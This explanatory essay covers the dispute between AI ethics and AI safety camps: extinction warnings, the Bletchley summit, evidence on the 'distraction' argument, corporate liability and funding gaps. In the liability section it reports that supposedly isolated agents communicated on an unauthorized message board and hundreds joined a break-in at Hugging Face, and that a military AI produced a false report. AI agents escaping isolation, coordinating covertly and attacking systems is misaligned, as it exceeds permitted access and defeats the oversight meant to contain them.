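The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had already said that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were "important and urgent" too, and that societies could manage several risks at once. Some signatories did not expect extinction. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote on his blog two days later that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had understood the sentence to mean that AI's risks, like those of pandemics and nuclear war, deserved serious attention without panic. The amount of press coverage surprised him.

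### How each exchange came to look like two camps

Three times by June, well-known scientists had warned of catastrophe, researchers who studied present harms had objected within days, and reporters had presented the disagreement as a contest.

Some headlines about the pause letter left out the experts' partial agreement with it. In Reuters' headline the experts "disown" the campaign, in Fox Business's they "slam" the letter, and in PC Gamer's they are "blasting" it. The text of Fox Business's article did report that the same experts supported some of the proposals. Three headlines are too few to show how most outlets covered the letter, but a conflict is easier to put in a headline than partial agreement.

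Interviewers also pushed people apart with their questions. Tapper asked Hinton about loyalty to colleagues, and Hinton answered by ranking dangers. Fast Company then asked Whittaker to respond to the ranking. Later in that interview, she said people fall into a kind of trance in front of chatbots. The interviewer suggested that this was "distracting us from actual threats", and Whittaker agreed. In the condensed interview that the magazine published, the interviewer was the first to use the word "distracting", and the magazine used "distraction" in its introduction.

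The conflict began with the researchers, however, not the press. Gebru and her co-authors chose the word "fearmongering", and Hinton volunteered his comparison. Reporters made the disagreement look total, when the two sides supported several of the same policies and mainly disagreed about what made AI dangerous and whom to trust with it.

### The Bletchley Park summit and Harris's speech

Governments then had to decide which dangers to discuss. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded to the extinction statement by writing that his government was "looking very carefully at this". A week later he announced an international summit on AI safety, which took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023.

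The organizers limited the summit mostly to two kinds of danger from "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. One was misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the other was loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. The British government said it did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or job losses, but thought other international and national processes were better suited to address them.

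More than 100 organizations and individuals criticized the summit in an open letter to Sunak on October 30. The Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, coordinated the letter with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories called the summit a "missed opportunity" because it had marginalized the communities and workers most affected by AI. Their examples included people fired by an algorithm and loan applicants unfairly profiled because of their identity or postcode. They also objected that the companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules. They did not dismiss future dangers, and argued that solving present problems would lay the groundwork for managing them.

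The program partly supports their complaint. Three of the four opening discussions about risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The fourth covered AI's effects on society, including elections, bias and inequality. AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British group that studies AI's effects on people, both attended, but trade unions had little involvement.

On the summit's first day, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London. She described an older man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit images, and about the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. Whittaker had used "existential" in the same sense in her interview six months earlier,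 though nothing indicates that Harris took it from her.

Earlier in the speech, Harris had also raised Hinton's concern, saying that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger "the very existence of humanity" and that these threats required global action. She then asked governments to deal with the full range of dangers. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union issued at Bletchley that day also mentions bias and privacy as well as "catastrophic" harm.

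The US announcements accompanying the speech were similarly mixed. They included draft rules for federal agencies' use of AI, with safeguards against discrimination, and a new AI Safety Institute to test advanced models.

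## The claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms

The distraction argument is the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention, money or regulation away from present harms. Crawford and Calo made an early version of this argument in 2016, and critics of the pause letter and the Bletchley Park summit repeated it. Its best-known statement is the *Nature* editorial of June 2023, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*.

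*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) identifies two complaints in the *Nature* editorial. One is that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other to build AI, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens calls for regulation. The other is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion, while other people get no say. *Nature* was objecting to one particular story about catastrophe rather than to all thinking about the subject, since the editorial also warned that an AI race makes catastrophic conflict more likely by speeding up the development of AI weapons.

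People who use the argument often run three claims together, and each needs different evidence.

- People worry less about present harms once they have heard about extinction. An experiment can test this by telling some people about extinction and then asking everyone how much they worry about, say, biased hiring software.
- Lawmakers and journalists spend their limited time on the wrong danger. Testing this requires counts of bills, hearings and articles, and some estimate of what lawmakers and journalists would have done otherwise.
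- Companies use the talk to escape liability for what their products do. The relevant evidence is in lobbying records, internal messages and court filings, and in whether judges and regulators accept the excuse.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a company could escape a lawsuit while the public worried as much as ever, and a newspaper could cut its coverage of bias without making any reader care less about it.

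### Whether people worry less about present harms

The best evidence on public worry comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

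Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated AI's existential risks, present harms and benefits. The questions covered how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans about capability. In May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about likelihood and impact instead, because they had realized that "capability" might mix the two. In June they asked 4,800 Americans about all three.

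The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If extinction talk distracts people, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for present harms. The table shows their effect on those ratings. The adjusted p-value indicates how easily chance alone could produce a difference that large, corrected for the 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. Researchers usually want this value to be below 0.05.

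| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | < 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

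Six of the seven effects are above zero, but only one clearly passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. In February, people who had read about extinction thought AI *more* capable of causing present harms, the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts. Perhaps fear of one danger from AI spreads to others, though the effect was weaker in June.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in perceived impact in May, which narrowly missed the threshold. Supporters of the distraction argument would predict such a drop, since biased hiring software may seem less important to someone who has just read about human extinction. The drop did not recur in the larger June experiment. The average of the two results, weighted by the number of participants, is a drop of about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. The June experiment was not an exact repeat, because it included no Britons and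 its participants rated every statement instead of one picked at random. A small effect, or one limited to Britain, is still possible.

In the June experiment, people in every group rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms were more likely. Their concern about present harms could therefore have fallen a good deal, but five headlines about extinction did not reliably reduce it.

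The experiments provide much less evidence about lawmakers, journalists and companies. Participants read five headlines in a few minutes, whereas the press covered extinction for months in 2023 and again in 2026. The extinction headlines also didn't displace other news in the experiments, since Hoes and Gilardi's control group read no headlines at all. But an editor with limited space may run a story about extinction instead of one about bias, and readers then never learn about the bias. Legislatures have limited time too, and a senator can hold fewer hearings on hiring software even if voters worry about it just as much. Surveys of readers also can't show whether a company has avoided a lawsuit.

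### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues noticed that critics usually make the distraction argument in interviews and opinion pieces, where they don't have to spell out the steps. Swoboda and colleagues wrote out the steps themselves.

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - technology executives dominate discussions of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
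   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders focus their bills on AI that does not exist yet.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms of today's AI.
3. Therefore, it distracts from dealing with those harms.

For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment did grow, and funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of extinction. Executives are prominent in policy debates, but they were already powerful, and tobacco and energy executives gained just as much influence by downplaying risks.

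Swoboda and colleagues see little sign that companies steer discussion toward the future. When Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Swoboda and colleagues also think scaring people would be a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened voters and politicians tend to want more of it.

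They reject the second premise too, because attention is not always a fixed quantity, and rules for today's systems may also make a catastrophe less likely. They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported". They concede that some distraction could occur in practice. For example, someone worried about bias might prioritize cleaning up training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

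Swoboda and colleagues give the most careful treatment of the argument so far, but they are too lenient toward extinction talk. The first premise requires all four effects at once, though a critic needs only one of them. Even if talk of extinction had nothing to do with the investment boom, companies could still be using it to change the subject. The conclusion also doesn't specify how much distraction there is, so conceding that there is some comes close to accepting it. They are really arguing against the stronger claim that the distraction is large.

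Some of Swoboda and colleagues' evidence about companies also fits the opposite view. They cite a complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks, and they take this to mean that OpenAI wanted to suppress talk of every kind of harm. But a company could well keep specific problems quiet and still find it useful to discuss remote ones in public.

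One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The distraction argument is aimed partly at the institute, so the institute has a stake in the paper's conclusion. Uuk's co-authors all work at universities and similar institutions, and they include Carina Prunkl, who helped devise the four dimensions for describing AI research. Uuk's affiliation is a good reason to check the paper's evidence, though it does not make the reasoning wrong.

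### What lawmakers and journalists did

Much of that evidence dates from late 2023, about half a year after the extinction statement. It covers five areas: policy, Google searches, the social media followings of AI ethics advocates, grants, and a comparison with environmentalism. The person who collected it works in AI governance, leans toward the safety side, and considered each part weak on its own.

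The most relevant evidence comes from policy. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, which it would be expected to neglect if talk of extinction had crowded out everything else. Between June and November 2023, members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, election interference and several other present concerns, though introducing a bill takes little effort.

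The Bletchley Park summit is some evidence that extinction talk distracts from present harms, because it concentrated on catastrophic dangers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with global problems, just as climate summits discuss warming more than habitat loss. Their reply is reasonable only if somebody was dealing with present harms elsewhere, as the British government said was happening.

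The search data start in January 2022 and cover fourteen people, organizations and topics connected with AI ethics or present concerns. A statistical model estimated how much searches for each one changed when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity normally varies. For ten of the fourteen, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Searches rose by 0.4 standard deviations for Emily Bender and 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, and fell by 0.3 for copyright and 0.1 for "AI ethics".

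The model assumes that, apart from general interest in AI, nothing drives both kinds of search at once. A single news event could easily violate that assumption, as when the pause letter sent people searching for both the danger and critics of the warnings. Social media followings have a similar weakness. Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan all gained followers in sudden jumps around the time extinction was in the news, but this may be because reporters wanted someone to argue with the people predicting doom. Such attention doesn't necessarily help people whose benefits an algorithm has cut off.

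In 2023, foundations also kept giving money to AI ethics groups, including Timnit Gebru's DAIR Institute. But foundations take months to decide on grants, so a few months without a drop in funding can rule out a sudden collapse but not a slower decline.

The comparison with environmentalism is the least conclusive. Air pollution contributes to about one in ten deaths worldwide, yet few people accuse climate campaigners of distracting from it. Rich countries mostly turned to climate change after they had made progress on air pollution, so the two causes did not compete in the way critics fear AI concerns will. But the complaint is much more common about AI because there is no agreement about the risk of extinction like the broad agreement among environmentalists that climate change is real and dangerous.

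All of this covers less than one year, and some of it is out of date because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Swoboda and colleagues add a later example from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Newsom argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as disruptive. The example shows that a politician can hear the case for catastrophic risk and still act on present harms. It doesn't show how much time legislators spent on the vetoed bill, or what they would otherwise have done with that time.

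In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years, and company leaders called for a slowdown. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) wrote that constant attention to end-of-the-world scenarios had made AI's real risks worse. Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, still valued Coxon's account for what it revealed about the thinking inside the two companies.

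Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found it suspicious that the executives issued their warnings just as people across the political spectrum were turning against the harms AI already causes. Her examples of this opposition are the mass resistance to data centers and the bans on AI in classrooms.

New York's school ban and the protests against data centers went ahead in the same weeks as the warnings about extinction, which weakens the claim that extinction talk crowds out attention to present harms. Lennard may still be right that executives would rather discuss extinction than wastewater. To find out whether the press followed them, someone would have to count the articles on each subject before and after September and compare the change with coverage of subjects unrelated to AI.

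### Whether companies escape liability

In the fall of 2026, Gebru focused her criticism on liability. On September 29, Trump and a group of technology executives signed voluntary AI safety standards at the White House. Two days later, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said that industry leaders were marketing faulty products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". She said they were lobbying to police themselves so that they would not be liable under existing laws, and she called this regulatory capture.

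She explained how this works in an interview with the Chinese news site The Paper, available on Eastmoney as *Don't Let "Runaway Models" Become an Excuse for Companies* (2026). Her main example was the break-in at Hugging Face. She said OpenAI's researchers trained models to exploit security flaws and then tested them without isolating them properly, and the models did what they had learned to do. In her view, the public should have asked why a company had neglected basic security. People instead discussed a superpowerful AI that had got loose, which made the company's incompetence look like a sign of how advanced its product was.

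Gebru is right about the isolation, but "the models did what they had learned to do" leaves out METR's August report that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Gebru does not accept METR's review as a real audit, because she considers its funders and staff too close to the companies. Even if METR is right, OpenAI is no less responsible, because the agents' abilities don't excuse its failure to isolate them.

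California's government seems to agree. It sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Talk of runaway AI has not kept OpenAI out of court. The lawsuit is only weeks old, though, and such talk could still help the company avoid liability if it blames the models in its defense and a judge accepts that argument.

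Lina Khan, who used to chair the Federal Trade Commission, also thinks existing law is strong enough. Wright (2026) writes in *A Reminder From Lina Khan* that no new laws are needed to prosecute AI executives, and that a 1934 Supreme Court decision already outlawed the kind of "race to the bottom" now feared among AI companies. If so, companies can escape liability only if officials choose not to act. Gebru thinks this happened at the White House, where Trump let the companies regulate themselves even though the United States already had ways to hold them responsible.

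Gebru also said that the story of a "machine god" does harm by persuading people to trust AI systems where lives are at stake. She was answering a question from The Paper about a case reported in US media, in which a military AI system wrongly identified an ordinary merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. Officers were preparing to stop and board the ship when one of them discovered that an AI had written the report on it and that the report was wrong. Gebru blamed the companies for misleading marketing and the users for acting on intelligence they had not checked.

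Extinction talk could plausibly lead an officer to trust an AI system more, but the officer could also trust it because it had worked well a hundred times before. To blame extinction talk, one would have to show that people who hear more of it rely more on AI. Most people who warn of extinction also say that nobody understands these systems well enough to trust them, which ought to make listeners rely on AI less.

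In the same interview, Gebru listed what she thinks the debate has pushed aside: data centers' use of water, the copying of writers' and artists' work, and chatbots' effects on children. She asked whether a company whose chatbot tells a child something dangerous will say that the chatbot, not the company, said it. This is the clearest version of the liability claim, and it does not depend on motives, because a court can reject that excuse without deciding whether the executives believe their own warnings. Lennard likewise thinks it hardly matters what they believe, because extinction talk is convenient for them either way.

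Arguments about motive are weaker. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru said that OpenAI and Anthropic had been amplifying talk of extinction ahead of selling shares to the public and because they wanted defense contracts. She added that they were now using it as an excuse *not* to sell shares. An explanation that covers both selling and not selling shares is hard to test. Anthropic went public two weeks after the interview, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

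In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball says the AI industry itself imposed the extinction story. The history doesn't support this, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom were warning of extinction before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Gebru's version of the argument holds up better against this objection. She points out that some of AI's funders, such as Elon Musk and the investor Jaan Tallinn, have feared it for as long as they have been involved. Their fear therefore seems sincere, though it can still benefit them commercially.

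Some people who work on AI safety also oppose present uses of AI. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, describes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* how he fought Google's AI deal with the Pentagon from inside the company and objected to Google's role in supplying immigration enforcement. Google signed the deal anyway, and Turner left. He had also tried to mobilize well-known AI researchers at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which he accuses of silence on the ethics of AI. His story is evidence that people who worry about future AI can also take risks to oppose present harms. It also suggests that many prominent people chose not to take those risks, which is the complaint Whittaker made about Hinton in 2023.

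### A contest between groups

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, has argued that people who say "X distracts from Y" are mainly expressing a contest between the group that cares about X and the group that cares about Y, rather than making a claim about attention. Football gets far more public attention than human extinction does, yet nobody in AI ethics complains that football distracts from present harms. The complaint makes more sense between rivals who want to advise the same governments and appear in the same newspapers.

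Gebru's history offers some support for this. She told Duran that in 2015 she asked Musk why he was so worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. Musk answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. Gebru was evidently willing to talk about threats to humanity, but she distrusts the claim that AI is one and the wealthy men who make it.

Byrnes's argument explains why the dispute is so bitter and why evidence has done little to settle it. But people can have a partisan reason for saying something true. The contest he describes is also partly about access to officials, and AI companies attended the Bletchley Park summit while trade unions mostly did not. If officials hear mainly from one group, they may well write rules for the problems that group raises, even if nobody set out to distract them. Safety researchers have their own reasons to deny that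 this happens, so we cannot tell which side is right by pointing out the rivalry.

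## Who pays for the work and who does it

AI safety receives far more philanthropic money than AI ethics, and most of it comes from one funder. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone.

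AI safety also makes up a growing share of the organization's giving. Its chief executive, Berger (2026), put its total giving in 2025 at over $1 billion in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, so AI safety made up about a third. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the organization was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, and AI safety's share would rise to about half.

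The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. Coefficient is hurrying because it thinks AI could transform society within a few years and wants groups to be ready for a wave of new donors. By comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave many people in the field their first grant, paid out just under $35 million from 2017 until its managers decided to close it, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

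The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists eleven funders. Its estimates add up to about $550 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion for 2026. Nearly three quarters of the 2025 total comes from Coefficient. Many of the numbers are guesses, and the totals count some money twice because funders give through one another. Other large donors include Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy people on their giving, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances.

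The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is harder to classify. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* announced more than $130 million in grants for biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Only some of this is AI safety, and the work on young people could just as well count as AI ethics.

### Money from the AI companies' own shares

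Much more may come from Anthropic's stock market listing. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund and matches employees' donations of stock. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

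Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, mentions an estimate of $40 billion a year for philanthropy of every kind. The estimate assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI both go public and that the new donors spend a tenth of their assets each year. Charities working on extreme poverty and animal welfare also expect a share of this money.

People who want to restrain AI companies will depend partly on those companies' share prices for funding. Moskovitz and Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. Justen valued the stake at more than $500 million, and a spokesperson said they moved it to avoid profiting personally. That removes the personal gain, but the nonprofit still has more to give away when Anthropic does well.

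### The foundations behind AI ethics

On November 1, 2023, the day of Kamala Harris's speech in London, ten foundations promised more than $200 million to reduce AI's harms and promote its responsible use. They included Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar, three of the main funders of AI ethics. It is unclear how much of the money was new. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Joins Philanthropic Coalition, Vice President Harris to Support Public Interest AI* (2023) describes the $200 million as money the group was going to invest, while Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* describes it as money the foundations already "have" invested. The foundations gave no end date, so a yearly figure can't be calculated.

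Six of the ten joined four other foundations in October 2025 to launch Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million commitment. The aim was to reduce wealthy developers' control over the technology, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025). MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five areas: democracy, education, culture, labor and security. Each foundation makes its own grants in these areas, and a shared fund makes others.

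The shared fund announced its first grants in May 2026. AI Now, Timnit Gebru's DAIR Institute and eight other organizations got $500,000 each, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Another $3 million went to a project led by the research group Data & Society, in which people will meet in public libraries to discuss how their communities should use AI. The fund set aside $10 million more for an open call, which opened in September. Humanity AI (2026) asked for projects led by workers, artists, students and teachers, including people who had never thought they had a role in shaping AI.

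Resolution's grant was 320 times the size of AI Now's or DAIR's. AI Now and DAIR have other income, including $1.1 million that DAIR received from Ford in 2023, but no AI ethics group in the first round got nearly as much as Coefficient now gives its largest grantees.

Universities pay for much AI ethics research through professors' salaries, which do not appear in these totals. Public research agencies contribute too. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation and Amazon each promised $10 million over three years for research on fairness in AI.

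| Funder | Amount | Period | What the figure counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million | 2024 | Commitments to technical safety, security, and recruiting and training people | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | 2025 | The same | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | 2026, forecast | The same | Coefficient Giving |
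| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 2025 | AI safety money it gave or advised others to give | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 2025 | Mostly work on existential risk from AI | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million | 2026 | Grants on biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and young people | Zaremba |
| Ten foundations' pledge | Over $200 million | Announced 2023, no end date | Reducing AI's harms and promoting responsible use; may include earlier grants | Open Society Foundations |
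| Humanity AI | $500 million | Five years from late 2025 | AI in democracy, education, culture, labor and security | MacArthur Foundation |
| Humanity AI's shared fund | Over $18 million | 2026 | First grants, plus $10 million for the open call | Ford Foundation |

Humanity AI averages $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025. The comparison is rough because some Humanity AI money pays for work few people would call AI ethics research, such as training journalists, and its total leaves out general grants to digital-rights groups that spend part of their time on AI. Coefficient's figures are for money committed, some of which will reach grantees years later.

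Some work also counts as both AI ethics and AI safety. A method that reveals why a model rejected a loan application might also help reveal whether a model is deceiving its users. Some funding fits neither field, such as the $50 million that OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes for 163 local nonprofits to explore how AI could help the people they serve.

These problems are too small to reverse the finding that philanthropic funders give more to AI safety than to AI ethics. Even if foundations gave AI ethics twice Humanity AI's yearly average, Coefficient alone would still commit about five times that amount to AI safety in 2026.

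### Teams inside companies and governments

Companies employ many people from both fields but rarely publish what they spend on them. The public information is mostly news of cuts. Microsoft's "ethics and society" team had about 30 members in 2020. Platformer reported that Microsoft reduced it to seven in October 2022 and eliminated it in March 2023, while executives were pressing to get OpenAI's models into products quickly. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's AI rules. Twitter dismissed almost all of its machine learning ethics team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team a year later and moved most of its members to work on generative AI.

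OpenAI did much the same to a safety team. In July 2023 it announced a new team to work out how to control superintelligent AI, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Fortune later reported that the team never received it. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

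Microsoft and OpenAI, then, seem to have put product launches ahead of both kinds of team, rather than favoring one kind over the other. A company could still replace ethics staff with safety staff without announcing it, and outsiders would need staffing figures for both to find out.

Governments also pay for AI safety. Britain initially gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. Berger told Smith that such institutes have struggled to keep their staff, and that philanthropy can help develop experts whom regulators may later hire.

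### Whether the two fields compete for the same donors

Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, argued in October 2023 that prioritizing hypothetical existential harms over existing ones shifts money as well as lawmakers' attention. If she is right about philanthropy, some donor should have cut its AI ethics grants to pay for AI safety, but the largest donors' announcements show no such cuts. Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar joined the $200 million pledge five months after the extinction statement, and later the larger Humanity AI.

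Coefficient's AI safety money was not diverted from AI ethics either. The organization started with global poverty, and its other main causes include global health and farm animal welfare. If Moskovitz and Tuna had never heard of AI safety, they would more likely have funded malaria nets than AI ethics work such as audits of hiring software.

A few donors pay for both AI ethics and AI safety. The Packard Foundation, one of Humanity AI's founders, gave $450,000 in 2025 and 2026 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, according to the foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. At these meetings, leading scientists discuss how to reduce AI's risks. Packard could have spent the $450,000 on AI ethics, but the sum is tiny compared with Humanity AI's budget. Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023) also mentions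 steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms".

The fields are more likely to compete for new donors. Anthropic's employees will soon have a great deal to donate, and Smith calls Coefficient a favorite of the company's executives. If most employees follow the executives, the funding gap will widen even if AI ethics loses no money. Some AI ethics groups might not want the donations. Gebru already distrusts METR partly because of who funds it.

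### The policy fellows in Washington

Money can also buy access to lawmakers. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped create the year before. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) described the arrangement as covert influence by an organization tied to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics feared that the fellows would turn Congress toward long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies immediately.

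Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. He said the AI industry was inserting its staff into Congress. Open Philanthropy was not an AI company, but it had been an early backer of OpenAI, its main donors still owned part of Anthropic, and one of its program leaders sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. These ties created a conflict of interest even if no fellow acted on it.

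Horizon responds that it is nonpartisan and exists to bring technical knowledge into government, not to promote particular policies. Congress does lack such knowledge. Most fellows have a background in AI or biotechnology, and they spend one or two years in their posts, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* recommends that donors support the program. It counts as a success the fact that every fellow who had finished had stayed in policy or public service, though a critic could cite the same fact as evidence of lasting influence.

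Neither side has shown what the fellows changed. To find out, someone would have to compare the bills and hearings of offices that took a fellow with those of similar offices that did not. There is a little evidence about a related case at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that also hosted Horizon fellows. RAND's head told staff in October 2023 that its analyses had informed a major executive action due the following week, apparently President Biden's order on AI. If people close to AI safety influenced that order, it still covered present harms.

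### Who does the work

The best-known critics in the disputes of 2023 were women, including Gebru, Margaret Mitchell, Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, while the best-known people warning of extinction were men, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky. We can infer little about thousands of researchers from a handful of famous people, and neither community has a membership list to sample from.

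The closest thing to a large survey of AI safety researchers is a 2022 survey of effective altruists by the research group Rethink Priorities, which about 3,500 people answered. Roughly two thirds were men and three quarters were white, and most were in their twenties or thirties. But the respondents volunteered, many effective altruists have nothing to do with AI, and many safety researchers are not effective altruists. Field's survey of AI experts included too few safety researchers to show who does safety work.

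Data on AI ethics researchers themselves are scarcer, but *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined where the people they study come from. It covered 128 papers with human participants from the FAccT conference's first five years. Although AI ethics researchers want to speak for people whom technology companies overlook, all the participants came from Western countries in 84% of these papers, and all came from the United States in 63%.

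The grants give some idea of which disciplines each side draws on. Coefficient pays for machine learning research and gave $10 million toward an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Humanity AI's first grants went to policy researchers, civil liberties advocates, journalists and community organizers.

Many people in AI ethics argue that who researchers are affects which harms they notice. Buolamwini, for example, found as a graduate student at MIT that face-detection software did not detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. In the Gender Shades audit, she and Gebru tested three commercial systems that classify people's gender from photographs. The worst misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A team of light-skinned men could have used such software for years without suspecting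 a problem.

The usual reply is that a claim's truth does not depend on who makes it. Anyone with the same photographs could have checked the audit's numbers. Whittaker said she heard a rich man speaking when Hinton ranked the dangers. His wealth may explain what he overlooked, but it is not evidence that machines will stay under control.

Both points are right, because the first is about which questions people ask and the second about whether their answers are correct. The first also works in AI safety's favor. Berger recalls that ten years ago people found it "really weird" to worry about AI, so a small and unusual group noticed something most others had missed.

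People's backgrounds affect which questions they ask, and this matters most among those who decide what to fund. A typical grant at Coefficient, the field's largest donor, now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. This speeds up grantmaking, but work on a harm that neither person notices may go unfunded there.

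## Disagreement about what AI systems can do

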